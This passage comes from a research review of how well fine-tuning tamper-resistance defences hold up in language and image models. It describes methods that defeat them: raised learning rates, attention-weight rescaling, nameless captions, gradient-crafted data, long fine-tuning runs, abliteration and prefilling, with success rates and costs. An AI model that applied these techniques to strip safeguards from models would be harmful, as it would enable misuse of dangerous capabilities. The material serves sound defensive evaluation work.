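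The paper that introduced TAR had already reported one of the defence's main weaknesses, which was that attacks using LoRA largely broke it. But these made up only 2 of the 28 attacks that Qi and colleagues counted in the paper's evaluation, and the headline result was an average over all 28. Suppose that 26 attacks leave the score at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average is 27.5%, which makes the defence look successful, but an attacker would choose one of the two attacks that work. The attacks were also less varied than their number suggests, because 20 of the 28 were versions of the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset.

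A limited claim can still be useful. Qi and colleagues compare it to a rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers can use that rating because it states the tools and the time. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, had similarly limited their conclusion to "the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". But changing the random seed was enough to defeat TAR, and no reader would think of a new seed as a different tool.

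### Changing one thing at a time

The retests of RepNoise and TAR covered only two defences and changed different things for each. Li and colleagues compared four immunization methods more systematically. They started with the attack each method's developers had used, then changed the attacker's data, fine-tuning settings or starting weights.

Three of the methods can protect image generators. IMMA starts with a model from which a style or object has already been erased and tries to stop an attacker from teaching it to the model again. According to *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025), IMMA simulates an attacker lowering the model's loss on the forbidden images and updates the model to raise that loss. MIMA extends the idea to several styles at once. CLAMP, which also works on image classifiers and language models, tries to shape the training dynamics so that even a long harmful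 run keeps being pulled back from the harmful capability. The fourth method is Zheng's condition-number immunization, which Li and colleagues tested on a classifier.

For IMMA and CLAMP, the harmful task was to imitate one of five artists. In the original attack, the attacker trains a small LoRA adapter on 20 images with captions that name the artist. Li and colleagues ran each attack on the model with and without immunization and compared the results using SGR. They measured how similar the generated images were to reference pictures. Those pictures also came from an image generator, so "Kinkade style" here means Stable Diffusion's imitation of Thomas Kinkade's style.

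Each row of the table is a separate attack, except the row that combines three data changes. The averages are simple means over the five artists.

| Change to the original attack | IMMA, Kinkade | IMMA, average | CLAMP, average | CLAMP, McKernan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.43 | 20.01 | 29.53 | 37.18 |
| Random noise in the images | 17.01 | 16.27 | 26.33 | 34.01 |
| Images from a different generator | 11.35 | 13.29 | 21.27 | 29.88 |
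| Captions without the artist's name | 9.13 | 9.13 | 23.62 | 32.91 |
| Pixel changes computed from the model | 13.07 | 12.57 | 23.53 | 33.44 |
| Last three data changes combined | 6.23 | 6.17 | 15.51 | 31.92 |
| Attention weights rescaled by 10 | 4.81 | 8.12 | 9.60 | 16.91 |
| Learning rate multiplied by 10 | 0.75 | 3.46 | 9.17 | 23.76 |

### Different data for the same harm

A developer who immunizes a model against a style has to represent the style with particular images and captions, and the attacker will have different ones. In the first data change, the attacker's images came from a newer version of Stable Diffusion and everything else stayed the same. IMMA's average SGR fell by a third.

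A common and much easier test holds back some images from the defender's own source. Abdalla and colleagues, who developed a later defence called GIFT, generated 40 images for each artist, immunized the model with half and attacked it with the other half. This checks that a defence hasn't just memorized certain pictures, but the attacker's images still have the same source and kind of caption. IMMA also did well in their experiments, where fine-tuning an IMMA model on Van Gogh's style kept producing pure noise. In the tests by Li and colleagues, IMMA's SGR for Van Gogh was 17.63 under the original attack and 5.09 at the higher learning rate. The two groups used different versions of the generator and different attack procedures, which may account for some of the difference.

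Changing the captions weakened IMMA more than changing the images did. The attacker's captions described the style without naming the artist. Li and colleagues found that, inside the model, immunization had amplified the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, other artists' names by 11 to 15, and random directions by about 1. IMMA's protection therefore depended largely on the name, which an attacker can leave out and still teach the model the style.

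The third data change requires access to the weights. The attacker uses the released model to calculate tiny pixel changes that increase its prediction errors, which gives fine-tuning a stronger signal. Random noise of the same maximum size served as a control. The calculated changes lowered SGR more than the noise did in all ten combinations of defence and artist, so access to the weights helps the attacker.

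Part of the fall in SGR can come from the change making the attack on the undefended model less successful, which is less worrying. With IMMA and Kelly McKernan's style, the calculated pixel changes raised the immunized model's average similarity by 0.024 but lowered the undefended model's by 0.035, so more than half of the narrowing in the gap between them came from the undefended model's drop. In most cases, the immunized model's gain was larger than the undefended model's drop.

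### Different settings and different starting weights

Raising the learning rate was the simplest change and, for IMMA, the most effective. A tenfold increase, which moves the weights further from the released ones, reduced IMMA's SGR to between 0.75 and 5.09 for the five artists. Increasing the rank of the LoRA adapter, which lets it change the weights in more directions, also helped the attacker, but less. The higher learning rates hardly changed the undefended model's results, so most of the gain from them came from defeating the defence.

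MIMA did worse when Li and colleagues tested it on four groups of two or three artists. Its SGR averaged 20.77 under the original attack, 8.20 with captions that left out the names, and −5.30 at ten times the learning rate. At that rate, the immunized model ended up imitating every artist in every group slightly better than the undefended model did, so the defence helped this attacker.

A more unusual attack rescales the weights without changing the released model's outputs. An attention layer, the part of the network that relates different parts of its input to each other, multiplies certain pairs of weight matrices together. Only the product of each pair affects the output, so the attacker can multiply one matrix by 10 and divide the other by 10.

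A simple example illustrates why this can alter fine-tuning. Let a = 2 and b = 3, so that their product is 6. Rescaling them to a = 20 and b = 0.3 leaves the product at 6. Now suppose that fine-tuning adds 0.1 to b. The product rises by 0.2 in the original model (2 × 3.1 = 6.2) but by 2 in the rescaled model (20 × 0.4 = 8), which is ten times as much. Adding 0.1 to a instead raises the product by 0.3 in the original model but by only 0.03 in the rescaled one.

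Rescaling therefore makes some parts of the layer easier to change and others harder. A defence that relies on how the model responds to small weight changes can become less effective, because the same changes now have different effects. Rescaling left the undefended model's similarity scores about the same or slightly lower, but it raised the immunized models' scores for all five artists under both IMMA and CLAMP.

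### Which figure can a developer report?

In the Kinkade column, IMMA's measured protection depends heavily on the choice of adversary. A developer who tested it only against the original attack would report an SGR of 18.43. Also testing the combined data changes would lower the figure to 6.23, and rescaling would bring it down to 4.81. At the higher learning rate, the SGR is 0.75 with a standard deviation of 2.98, which is indistinguishable from no protection.

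The similarity scores show the same pattern. Under the original attack, the undefended model averaged 0.74 and the IMMA model 0.61. At ten times the learning rate, the undefended model stayed at 0.74 and the IMMA model rose to 0.73, so an attacker who can choose the learning rate can remove almost all of the measured protection.

If the threat model allows all these attacks, only the figure of 0.75 in the column supports a claim about protection. Even that figure may overstate protection, because Li and colleagues didn't combine the higher learning rate with rescaling or with the data changes. A developer could still validly report 18.43 as the result for the original attack.

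CLAMP held up better on McKernan's style. Its SGR began at 37.18 and never fell below 16.91, the value after rescaling. (The published similarity scores for the rescaling attack imply an SGR nearer 23 than 17, so the exact value is uncertain.) Changing the data had little effect, and combining all three data changes left an SGR of 31.92. Against every attack in the table, the immunized model remained clearly worse at imitating her than the undefended one. But for Kilian Eng's style, CLAMP's SGR fell from 21.47 to 1.17 at the higher learning rate. The same method can give useful protection for one artist and almost none for another. Testing only the original attack would not have revealed this difference, since IMMA and CLAMP both began with an SGR of at least 17 for every artist.

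### Classifiers

The tests on image classifiers confirm that a different optimizer or altered inputs can weaken condition-number immunization. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on a ResNet-18 immunized with Zheng's method. The original attack already used the best learning rate for each dataset, so they changed the optimizer to Adam. In another test, they kept the optimizer and made small, calculated changes to the attacker's images. The table gives the SGR.

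| Harmful task | Original attack | Adam | Calculated pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 20.99 | 14.5 | −2.25 |
| Dishes (Food-101) | 4.65 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Flowers (Flowers-102) | 5.61 | 0.93 | −1.43 |
| Vehicles in web photos (VMMRdb-196) | 35.58 | 10.09 | 26.55 |

(The Adam value for Stanford Cars comes from the two accuracies, 35.60% without immunization and 30.44% with it.)

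The pixel changes work by undoing what the defence does to the features. Condition-number immunization concentrates the harmful task's features in fewer directions. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the features use, and equals k when they spread evenly over k directions. For the car images, immunization lowered the ratio from 2.02 to 1.49, and the attacker's pixel changes raised it to 3.20. On the vehicle photos, the attacker reversed only about half of this reduction, and this was also the dataset where most of the protection survived.

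CLAMP's classifier results followed the same pattern. Pixel changes lowered its SGR from 38.05 to 16.95 on the car images and from 20.58 to 4.78 on the flowers.

Some of these defences gave little protection even against the original attack method. On Flowers-102, an attacker using that method averaged 71% accuracy with the immunized model and 75% without immunization, a difference too small to matter to most attackers.

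Because a real developer may not have the harmful images, Li and colleagues also immunized the classifier using synthetic images generated from the class names, then attacked it with real ones. SGR dropped from 20.99 to 6.71 on the car models and from 35.58 to 6.45 on the vehicle photos, and it fell below zero on the flowers. The attack was unchanged, so a defence can fail because the developer's data represent the harmful task slightly inaccurately.

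### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from image models. On language models, Li and colleagues tested only one defence, CLAMP, and only one kind of change, which was to the training data. They used three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. The attacker fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 238 harmful requests and answers, and two moderation models judged each model's responses to 358 other harmful requests.

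After the original attack, the immunized models gave harmful answers to between 0.56% and 4.81% of requests, depending on the model and the judge. The attacker then used the immunized model's gradients to search for a short string of tokens that made harmful answers more likely, and added it to every request in the training data. Fine-tuning on the altered data raised the rates to between 59.84% and 82.34%. As a control, Li and colleagues instead used the best of a very large number of random strings. This produced harmful rates at least 45 percentage points lower, so using the gradients made the attack much more effective.

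Results for one of the three models suggest that the original attack was too weak to test the defence. The immunized version gave harmful answers to 1.24% of the requests, according to one judge, for an SGR of 79.55, which implies that the undefended model reached only about 6%. CLAMP's apparent four-fifths reduction was therefore measured against very little harm. With the altered data, fine-tuning was far more effective on both models, and the immunized version lost its advantage, reaching 59.84% compared with 57.76% for the undefended one.

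This appendix can't show whether language-model defences also depend on captions, sources or starting weights, as IMMA does. Li and colleagues didn't try rescaling the attention layers that language models also have. The retests of RepNoise and TAR, and BECON's failure at a higher learning rate, are better evidence that language-model defences can depend on small details of the attack.

### Training against the expected change

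Li and colleagues call the problem overfitting to the attacker's configuration. Just as an overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on new examples, an immunized model may resist the simulated attacker but few others. The natural remedy would be to train against more varied attackers, or at least against the one that broke the defence.

They tried this for the captions by immunizing with five different ones per artist instead of one. Protection against the original attack hardly changed, but attacks using captions without the artist's name still worked. The average SGR against these attacks was 8.80, compared with 9.13 before, so the extra captions made little difference. This was a weak test of the remedy, because all five captions contained the artist's name. A better test of whether variety helps would be to immunize with a range of captions that omit the name, then attack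 with other nameless captions.

The learning-rate experiment was fairer to the defender because Li and colleagues set the simulated attacker's rate to three times the original and then attacked at that same rate. If a mismatch had caused the failure, matching the rates should have restored the protection. But both defences scored lower than when the rates differed. IMMA's average SGR fell from 6.80 to 6.00, and CLAMP's fell from 20.61 to 14.73, with worse results for all five artists.

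Overfitting therefore doesn't seem to explain all the results. It fits the caption results well, since the defence was visibly tied to the artist's name, but the higher learning rate may just be a stronger attack that these methods can't resist even when they train against it. A developer might fix the first problem by simulating more varied attackers, but probably not the second. Li and colleagues tried only these two remedies and leave better immunization to future work, so their results don't rule out a method that could use a wider range of attackers well.

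## How long should the test attack be allowed to train?

IMMA's protection disappeared when the attacker took larger training steps. An attacker can also take more steps without understanding the defence. Yet most tests stop after a number of steps the researchers chose in advance, such as the 500 in the main attacks on TAR.

A fixed limit makes sense if somebody can enforce it. The provider of a fine-tuning service can cap the number of passes over a customer's data, so a defence there only needs to hold until that cap. Nobody can cap the training of an attacker who has the weights. This attacker can check the model after each stretch of training and stop when it complies. The developer could prepare for longer attacks before release, but the attacker moves second and can train for longer still.

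Researchers who test image classifiers have faced the same problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, notes that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000. It advises testers to plot the attack's success rate against the number of iterations, and to check that doubling the iterations does not change it.

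*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence that needed this check. Its developers had reported that the classifier kept 48.4% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 iterations and to 10% with 250. More iterations didn't lower it further, so the attack had converged. But repeating the attack three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7%, and a different kind of attack lowered it to 0%. Accuracy can therefore level off under one attack and still fall further under another.

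### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues ran longer fine-tuning attacks on six defences: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each defence to four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). They then used LoRA to train each defended model on 9,000 pairs of harmful requests and answers. Each run made three passes over this data, which took 3,375 steps of eight examples. They repeated the attack at three learning rates, the largest ten times the smallest, for a total of 72 runs. They also attacked the undefended models the same way.

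Each model was tested at 21 checkpoints, close together at first and further apart later. Each test measured the model's StrongREJECT harm score on 1,000 new harmful requests and its accuracy on 600 general multiple-choice questions.

In all 72 runs, the harm score was higher at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). In most runs, harm rose during the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defences may not have given the developer much extra time.

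The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harm score | General accuracy, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model more harmful and better at answering general questions. On Llama-3.1 at the same learning rate, all six defended models ended with harm scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

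The results for CTRAP and for VAA on Qwen3 are harder to judge because the model lost general ability as it became more harmful. CTRAP is designed to cause this kind of loss, and Zephyr lost about 13% of its accuracy. This fails the 10% utility bound that Hossain and colleagues use, but many attackers would accept it. With VAA, Qwen3 lost 44% and ended close to the accuracy of guessing among four options, so this attacker gained little of use.

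VAA on Zephyr is the exception. Its harm score stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. However, the defended model was already much less accurate than the original before the attack (0.425 compared with 0.664), and a developer who cared about stability would probably not release it. Zloczower and colleagues also can't say whether VAA would survive a longer attack.

Harm rose in all 72 runs, but that count includes rises as small as 0.022, so the average rise and the comparison on Llama-3.1 are better evidence. Each run used a single random seed, and the attack used a single dataset. The researchers had also used the general-ability questions to choose the settings for four of the defences. The second and third passes repeated the same 9,000 examples, so the experiment shows the effect of an attacker training for longer, but not of an attacker finding more data.

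### How to read a cost curve

Zloczower and colleagues call their plots of harm and general ability against the amount of training cost curves. Let H(t) be the harm score after t steps, U(t) the model's general ability, φ the highest harm score that the defender will accept, and ε the utility bound. The cost of the attack in steps is then the smallest t for which

H(t) > φ and U(t) ≥ (1 − ε) × U(0).

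A test with one checkpoint can't locate this point. It shows only whether the model meets both conditions at that checkpoint.

The learning-rate schedule can distort both ends of the curve. In these runs, the learning rate rose from zero over the first 337 steps, so at step 100 it had reached only about 30% of its peak. An attacker who planned to train for only 100 steps would raise it sooner and might do more damage. The early part of the curve can therefore overstate how much training an attack needs.

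The learning rate fell towards zero as the run approached step 3,375, so the harm curve would have flattened there even if further training could have increased harm. To check whether doubling the number of steps changes the result, a tester therefore needs a new run of 6,750 steps with its own learning-rate schedule.

Even a proper doubling check can mislead if the defence creates a plateau. In Nguyen's tests, doubling the attack on Booster from 5 to 10 passes made little difference, so a tester might reasonably have stopped there. But doubling it again, to 20 passes, raised the unsafe rate about ninefold.

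*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* has a better stopping rule for attacks that alter images. It recommends raising the limit on how much the attacker may alter an image until the attack always succeeds. For fine-tuning, a tester could continue training until the defended model is as harmful as the undefended one, its general ability has collapsed, or the attack has used up the budget in the threat model. If the budget runs out first, the tester can claim resistance only up to that budget.

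### A defence that lasted 10,000 steps

Some models have resisted much longer attacks because they never learned the hazardous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a small classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% of total training compute.

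O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the WMDP biology questions, which were easy to game because always picking the longest answer gave 46% accuracy. They therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 35%, where guessing gives 25%. In a second format, where a model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Filtering caused no apparent loss of general ability.

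O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology text, for up to 10,000 steps of 16 text sequences each. They ran full fine-tuning twice and LoRA twice. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a defence applied after pretraining that disrupts the activations produced by hazardous text. They report a more than tenfold improvement over existing post-training defences. The same attack with ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

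To put the 10,000 steps in context, they listed the longest attacks in ten earlier papers that tried to restore biology knowledge to models with at least a billion parameters. Łucki and colleagues (2024) had run the most steps, but with only one example per step. The last column of the table multiplies the steps by the batch size, which gives an upper limit on the number of examples the model saw, counting repeats. (The true number may be lower, because a paper's longest run and largest batch can come from different experiments.)

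| Tests | Most steps | Largest batch | Steps × batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four papers with the shortest attacks | 8–20 | 2–64 | 32–1,024 |
| Three other papers | 398–1,570 | 4–32 | 5,880–12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues, retesting TAR | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

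A short attack can show that a defence has failed. If 20 steps restore the knowledge, there is no need to continue. But if the attack fails after 20 steps, the tester has learned very little.

Filtering seems to work much less well for refusals. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from its training data. The model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than an unfiltered version. They suspect that filtering can keep out precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, but not a general willingness to comply.

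Filtering may not always keep out knowledge either, since OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data had little measurable effect on the model's biology results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the details of the filter matter. Developers often don't publish enough of them to allow a comparison.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* also had a weakness that requires no training to exploit. They could answer biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage. The 10,000 steps therefore measure how hard it is to put the knowledge back into the weights, which an attacker with the right documents may not need to do. (O'Brien and colleagues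 note that such an attacker could also read the documents without the model's help.)

These models were also small, had no chat training and were less capable than other open models of their size. The tests used harmless multiple-choice questions about biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It is still unknown whether a more capable model would take as long to learn such knowledge.

### Thousands of examples or hundreds of steps?

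Casper and colleagues compare what developers claim for their defences with what outside testers find. Developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers test the defences, the best ones last only several hundred steps. (The comparison covers defences added after pretraining, not filtering.)

Hossain and colleagues repeat this observation but give both figures in steps, which makes the drop look larger than the original wording supports. A step normally uses a batch of examples. With a batch size of 32, for instance, 300 steps use 9,600 examples, so "thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" could describe the same attack.

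The retests of RepNoise and TAR are better evidence that outside testing lowers the estimate, because they included the developers' own attacks. A claim about how long a defence lasts should give the batch size and the number of distinct examples as well as the number of steps, to avoid confusion over units.

### One score for the whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a way to summarize a cost curve in one number. They fine-tune all of a model's weights on biology text for 500 steps and test it every 100 steps. Safety, S(t), is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong. Capability, C(t), is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. They multiply the two, so that a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time, and add up the result over the attack:

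TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) × C(t) dt

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral, and T is the length of the attack. The published scores are all between 0 and 1, so they appear to be the integral divided by T, which is the average over the run.

Suppose that two defended models both keep a capability of 0.60 throughout a 500-step attack. Their safety changes as follows:

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
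|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Defence B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At step 500, both models have a score of 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, so comparing only the final models would show a tie. If the scores change steadily between checkpoints, the integral is 211.5 for A and 103.5 for B. Dividing by 500 gives averages of 0.423 and 0.207, which shows that A resisted the attack for much longer.

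The size of A's lead depends on where the tester stops. If both models stay at 0.18 until step 5,000, the averages become 0.204 and 0.183. An attacker willing to train for 500 steps gets an equally harmful model from either one. The integral therefore measures delay and can't replace the worst-case harm score.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models, and Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini ranked first with a score of 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. A model can score high because it had little biology knowledge to begin with, even if the attack works as well on it as on any other model. Testers therefore need to compare the same model with and without a defence to judge how well the defence works.

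The closest comparison in the study was between an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.316, and a Llama 3 8B defended with latent adversarial training, which scored 0.321. Latent adversarial training trains a model under disturbances to its internal activations. The defended model's lead of 0.005 is no evidence that the defence helped, because the two models are different versions of Llama and changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by 0.022.

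TAR came last with 0.145, because its average capability was only 0.144. Its average safety was 0.917, but a model that guessed among four answers would score about 0.75. TAR's model answered both kinds of question less accurately than guessing would, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer. Multiplying safety by capability does correctly penalize a model this badly damaged.

### Is delay worth having?

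Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If they're right, a defence can only increase how much training or data an attacker needs, and its value depends on the size of that increase.

Computing time adds little to the price of an attack. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Pretraining one of the models took roughly 15,600 processor-hours on the slightly older H100, and attacking it took about 0.2% as many. At the same speed, the extra 400 steps that defence A gains over defence B would take about 40 minutes and cost $4.

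Larger models cost more to attack, but the cost is not prohibitive. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of compute. If a defence made this attack ten times as expensive, it would still cost less than $2,000.

Delay matters more when an attacker has to search for settings that work. Forty trials of the *Deep Ignorance* attack would cost about $4,000 and take four weeks on the same two processors. That could discourage a casual attacker, but probably not a well-funded group. Longer training also requires little extra skill. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code, equipment and expertise to run thousands.

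Data may be a more serious obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good training data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. But they acknowledge that it is poorly understood how the effort spent on such data affects the attack's success. Data is also an obstacle mainly when the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, since ten examples can be enough to remove refusals from a model that already has it.

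A defence that only delays damage is most useful when training would stop anyway. An honest user stops training when the model can do the intended task, so a defence that outlasts ordinary fine-tuning can prevent accidental damage. It can also protect a fine-tuning service that limits how long its customers may train.

Delaying attacks on an open-weight model does less to stop unskilled users, because they can download a version that someone else has already attacked. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The delay therefore has to be long enough to deter the most persistent person who is able and willing to share the result.

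## Which attacks need no fine-tuning?

An attacker who holds the weights can skip fine-tuning and instead edit the weights directly, write the start of the model's answer, or alter its activations while it runs. These attacks add no harmful knowledge to the model. They can work because many fine-tuning defences don't remove the harmful knowledge it already has and only make harmful training slow or self-defeating.

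TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM, which makes harmful training damage the model's other abilities, both depend on the attacker training the model by gradient descent. An attacker who doesn't do this only has to overcome the model's refusals, and Kuo and colleagues point out that harmful fine-tuning often does no more than that.

The developer of an open-weight model needs to include weight edits in its threat model, but the provider of a fine-tuning service can reasonably leave them out because its customers never receive the weights.

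### How the attacks work

Abliteration suppresses a chat model's refusals by changing how it represents requests. The activations in one layer are a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. On average, harmful requests produce points in a different part of this space from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that the direction from one group to the other largely controls refusal. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, reports that they showed this in 13 chat models. Adding the direction to a model's activations made it refuse, and removing it suppressed refusals. An attacker can remove the direction while the model runs, or edit the weights so that it stays removed.

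Refusal probably involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model couldn't do. Removing a direction left some of the refusal behaviour intact. So if abliteration fails on a defended model, the tester may simply have removed the wrong direction or too few directions.

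Prefilling is a simpler attack, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer so that it already agrees to the request, and the model continues from there. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can do this because they control all the text it receives. Refusals usually come in the first few tokens, so the model may already be past the point where it would have refused.

An attacker can also disturb the activations in other ways, adding numbers that make a harmful answer more likely. The disturbance need not follow a refusal direction and can differ between requests. The attacker may need gradients to find it, but the weights stay unchanged. Vaccine trains a model against disturbances up to a fixed size, and an attacker can use larger ones. Hossain and colleagues include an attack on internal representations in their tests because their attacker has full access to the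 activations as well as the weights.

### SEAM and TAR without the training

Kuo, Smith and Yadav trained models with SEAM or TAR, then attacked them with abliteration and prefilling. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they also used smaller Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. The harmful requests came from the public collections BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench. A 13-billion-parameter judge model from HarmBench classified each exchange of request and answer as harmful or not. The table shows the attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model on BeaverTails.

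| Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

Abliteration removes most of SEAM's protection, although SEAM looks like an excellent defence before the attack. On AdvBench and HarmBench, abliteration raised SEAM's rate of harmful responses above 90%.

TAR held up much better, though perhaps partly because it had damaged the model. The model with TAR scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% with SEAM and 68.0% without a defence. A less capable model will also give fewer usable harmful answers. Kuo and colleagues tested only a version of TAR that trains refusals, so these results don't cover the versions that Tamirisa and colleagues built to restrict hazardous knowledge.

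The other two benchmarks don't help much in judging TAR, because Kuo and colleagues give two different success rates for the same attack on each. On AdvBench the rate is 62% in the main comparison and 68% in a later breakdown. On HarmBench it is 33% and 77%, a difference large enough to change the conclusion. The BeaverTails figure of 26% is the same in both places. (The smallest Llama model with SEAM has a similar problem on BeaverTails, where its abliteration rate is 23%, 38% or 43%.)

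The best attack also depended on the model. On a small Gemma model, abliteration succeeded 76% of the time against TAR, so TAR's resistance on Llama did not carry over. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, abliteration succeeded 16% of the time and prefilling 34%, but combining them raised the rate to 63%. Testing that model with abliteration alone would have made SEAM look fairly effective.

### Ninety-six tries

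The abliteration figures count an attack on a request as successful if at least one of many edited versions of the model gave a harmful answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Kuo and colleagues made 96 versions, varying where and how strongly they applied the edit, and put every request to all 96.

They also reported what happens with fewer versions, chosen at random.

| Versions tried per request | SEAM | TAR |
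|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 16% | 12% |
| 10 | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 39% | 19% |
| 96 | 73% | 26% |

Abliteration with a single random version raises the success rate only from 2% to 4% for SEAM and leaves it at 5% for TAR. But an attacker would try several versions and keep the best one, whose success rate must lie between 4% and 73% for SEAM. The best version's rate matters most for people who download an edited model from someone else, because they get one version rather than all 96.

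The two defences differ in a way that shows only with the extra tries. If each version had an independent 4% chance of success on every request, at least one of the 96 versions would succeed on 98% of requests. SEAM's actual figure was fairly close to that. For TAR, the same calculation gives 99%, but the actual figure was 26%, so about three quarters of the requests failed with every edit that Kuo and colleagues tried.

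Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object to comparing success rates that count different things. They liken it to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Their examples are prompt-based attacks, but the objection applies here too. The 2% for SEAM comes from one unmodified model and the 73% from the best of 96 edited ones, so the difference mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of repeated attempts.

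Sampling many answers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, so a judge that is accurate enough for one answer may not be accurate enough for the best of 96. Suppose the judge wrongly calls a harmless answer harmful 1% of the time, independently for each answer. Over 96 harmless answers to the same request, the chance of at least one false success is 62%. Real mistakes are not independent, and TAR's 26% shows that the actual rate of false successes must have been lower than that.

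The utility bound needs the same care. Kuo and colleagues checked general ability after abliteration, but only on a single edited version chosen in advance. MMLU fell by only 1.5 points for SEAM and rose by one point for TAR. The worst-case formula requires one attacked model that is both harmful and capable, and a success rate pooled over 96 models doesn't show that any of them is both.

None of this makes SEAM an adequate defence for open weights. An attacker with a few specific questions can easily run 96 edited versions, and 20 were enough for 39% of the requests.

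### Other models, with less consistent results

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested the same idea on three other models: Qwen3.5-9B, a Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive defence, and SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. One family of attacks combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other removed refusal from the model's internal representations. The attacks substantially increased harmful responses, and the researchers concluded that safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning remain brittle against these attacks, which need fewer resources. They recommend that developers test prompts, representations and weights before releasing a model.

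SafeLM is the interesting case because its safety comes from pretraining as well as later refusal training. According to *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the model, its developers rewrote unsafe pretraining text to frame it more responsibly and added examples of refusals for the most toxic material. After harmless fine-tuning, the model trained with the full recipe had an attack success rate of 20.0%, the lowest of the variants they compared. This finding applies to honest users, and the workshop result doesn't contradict it.

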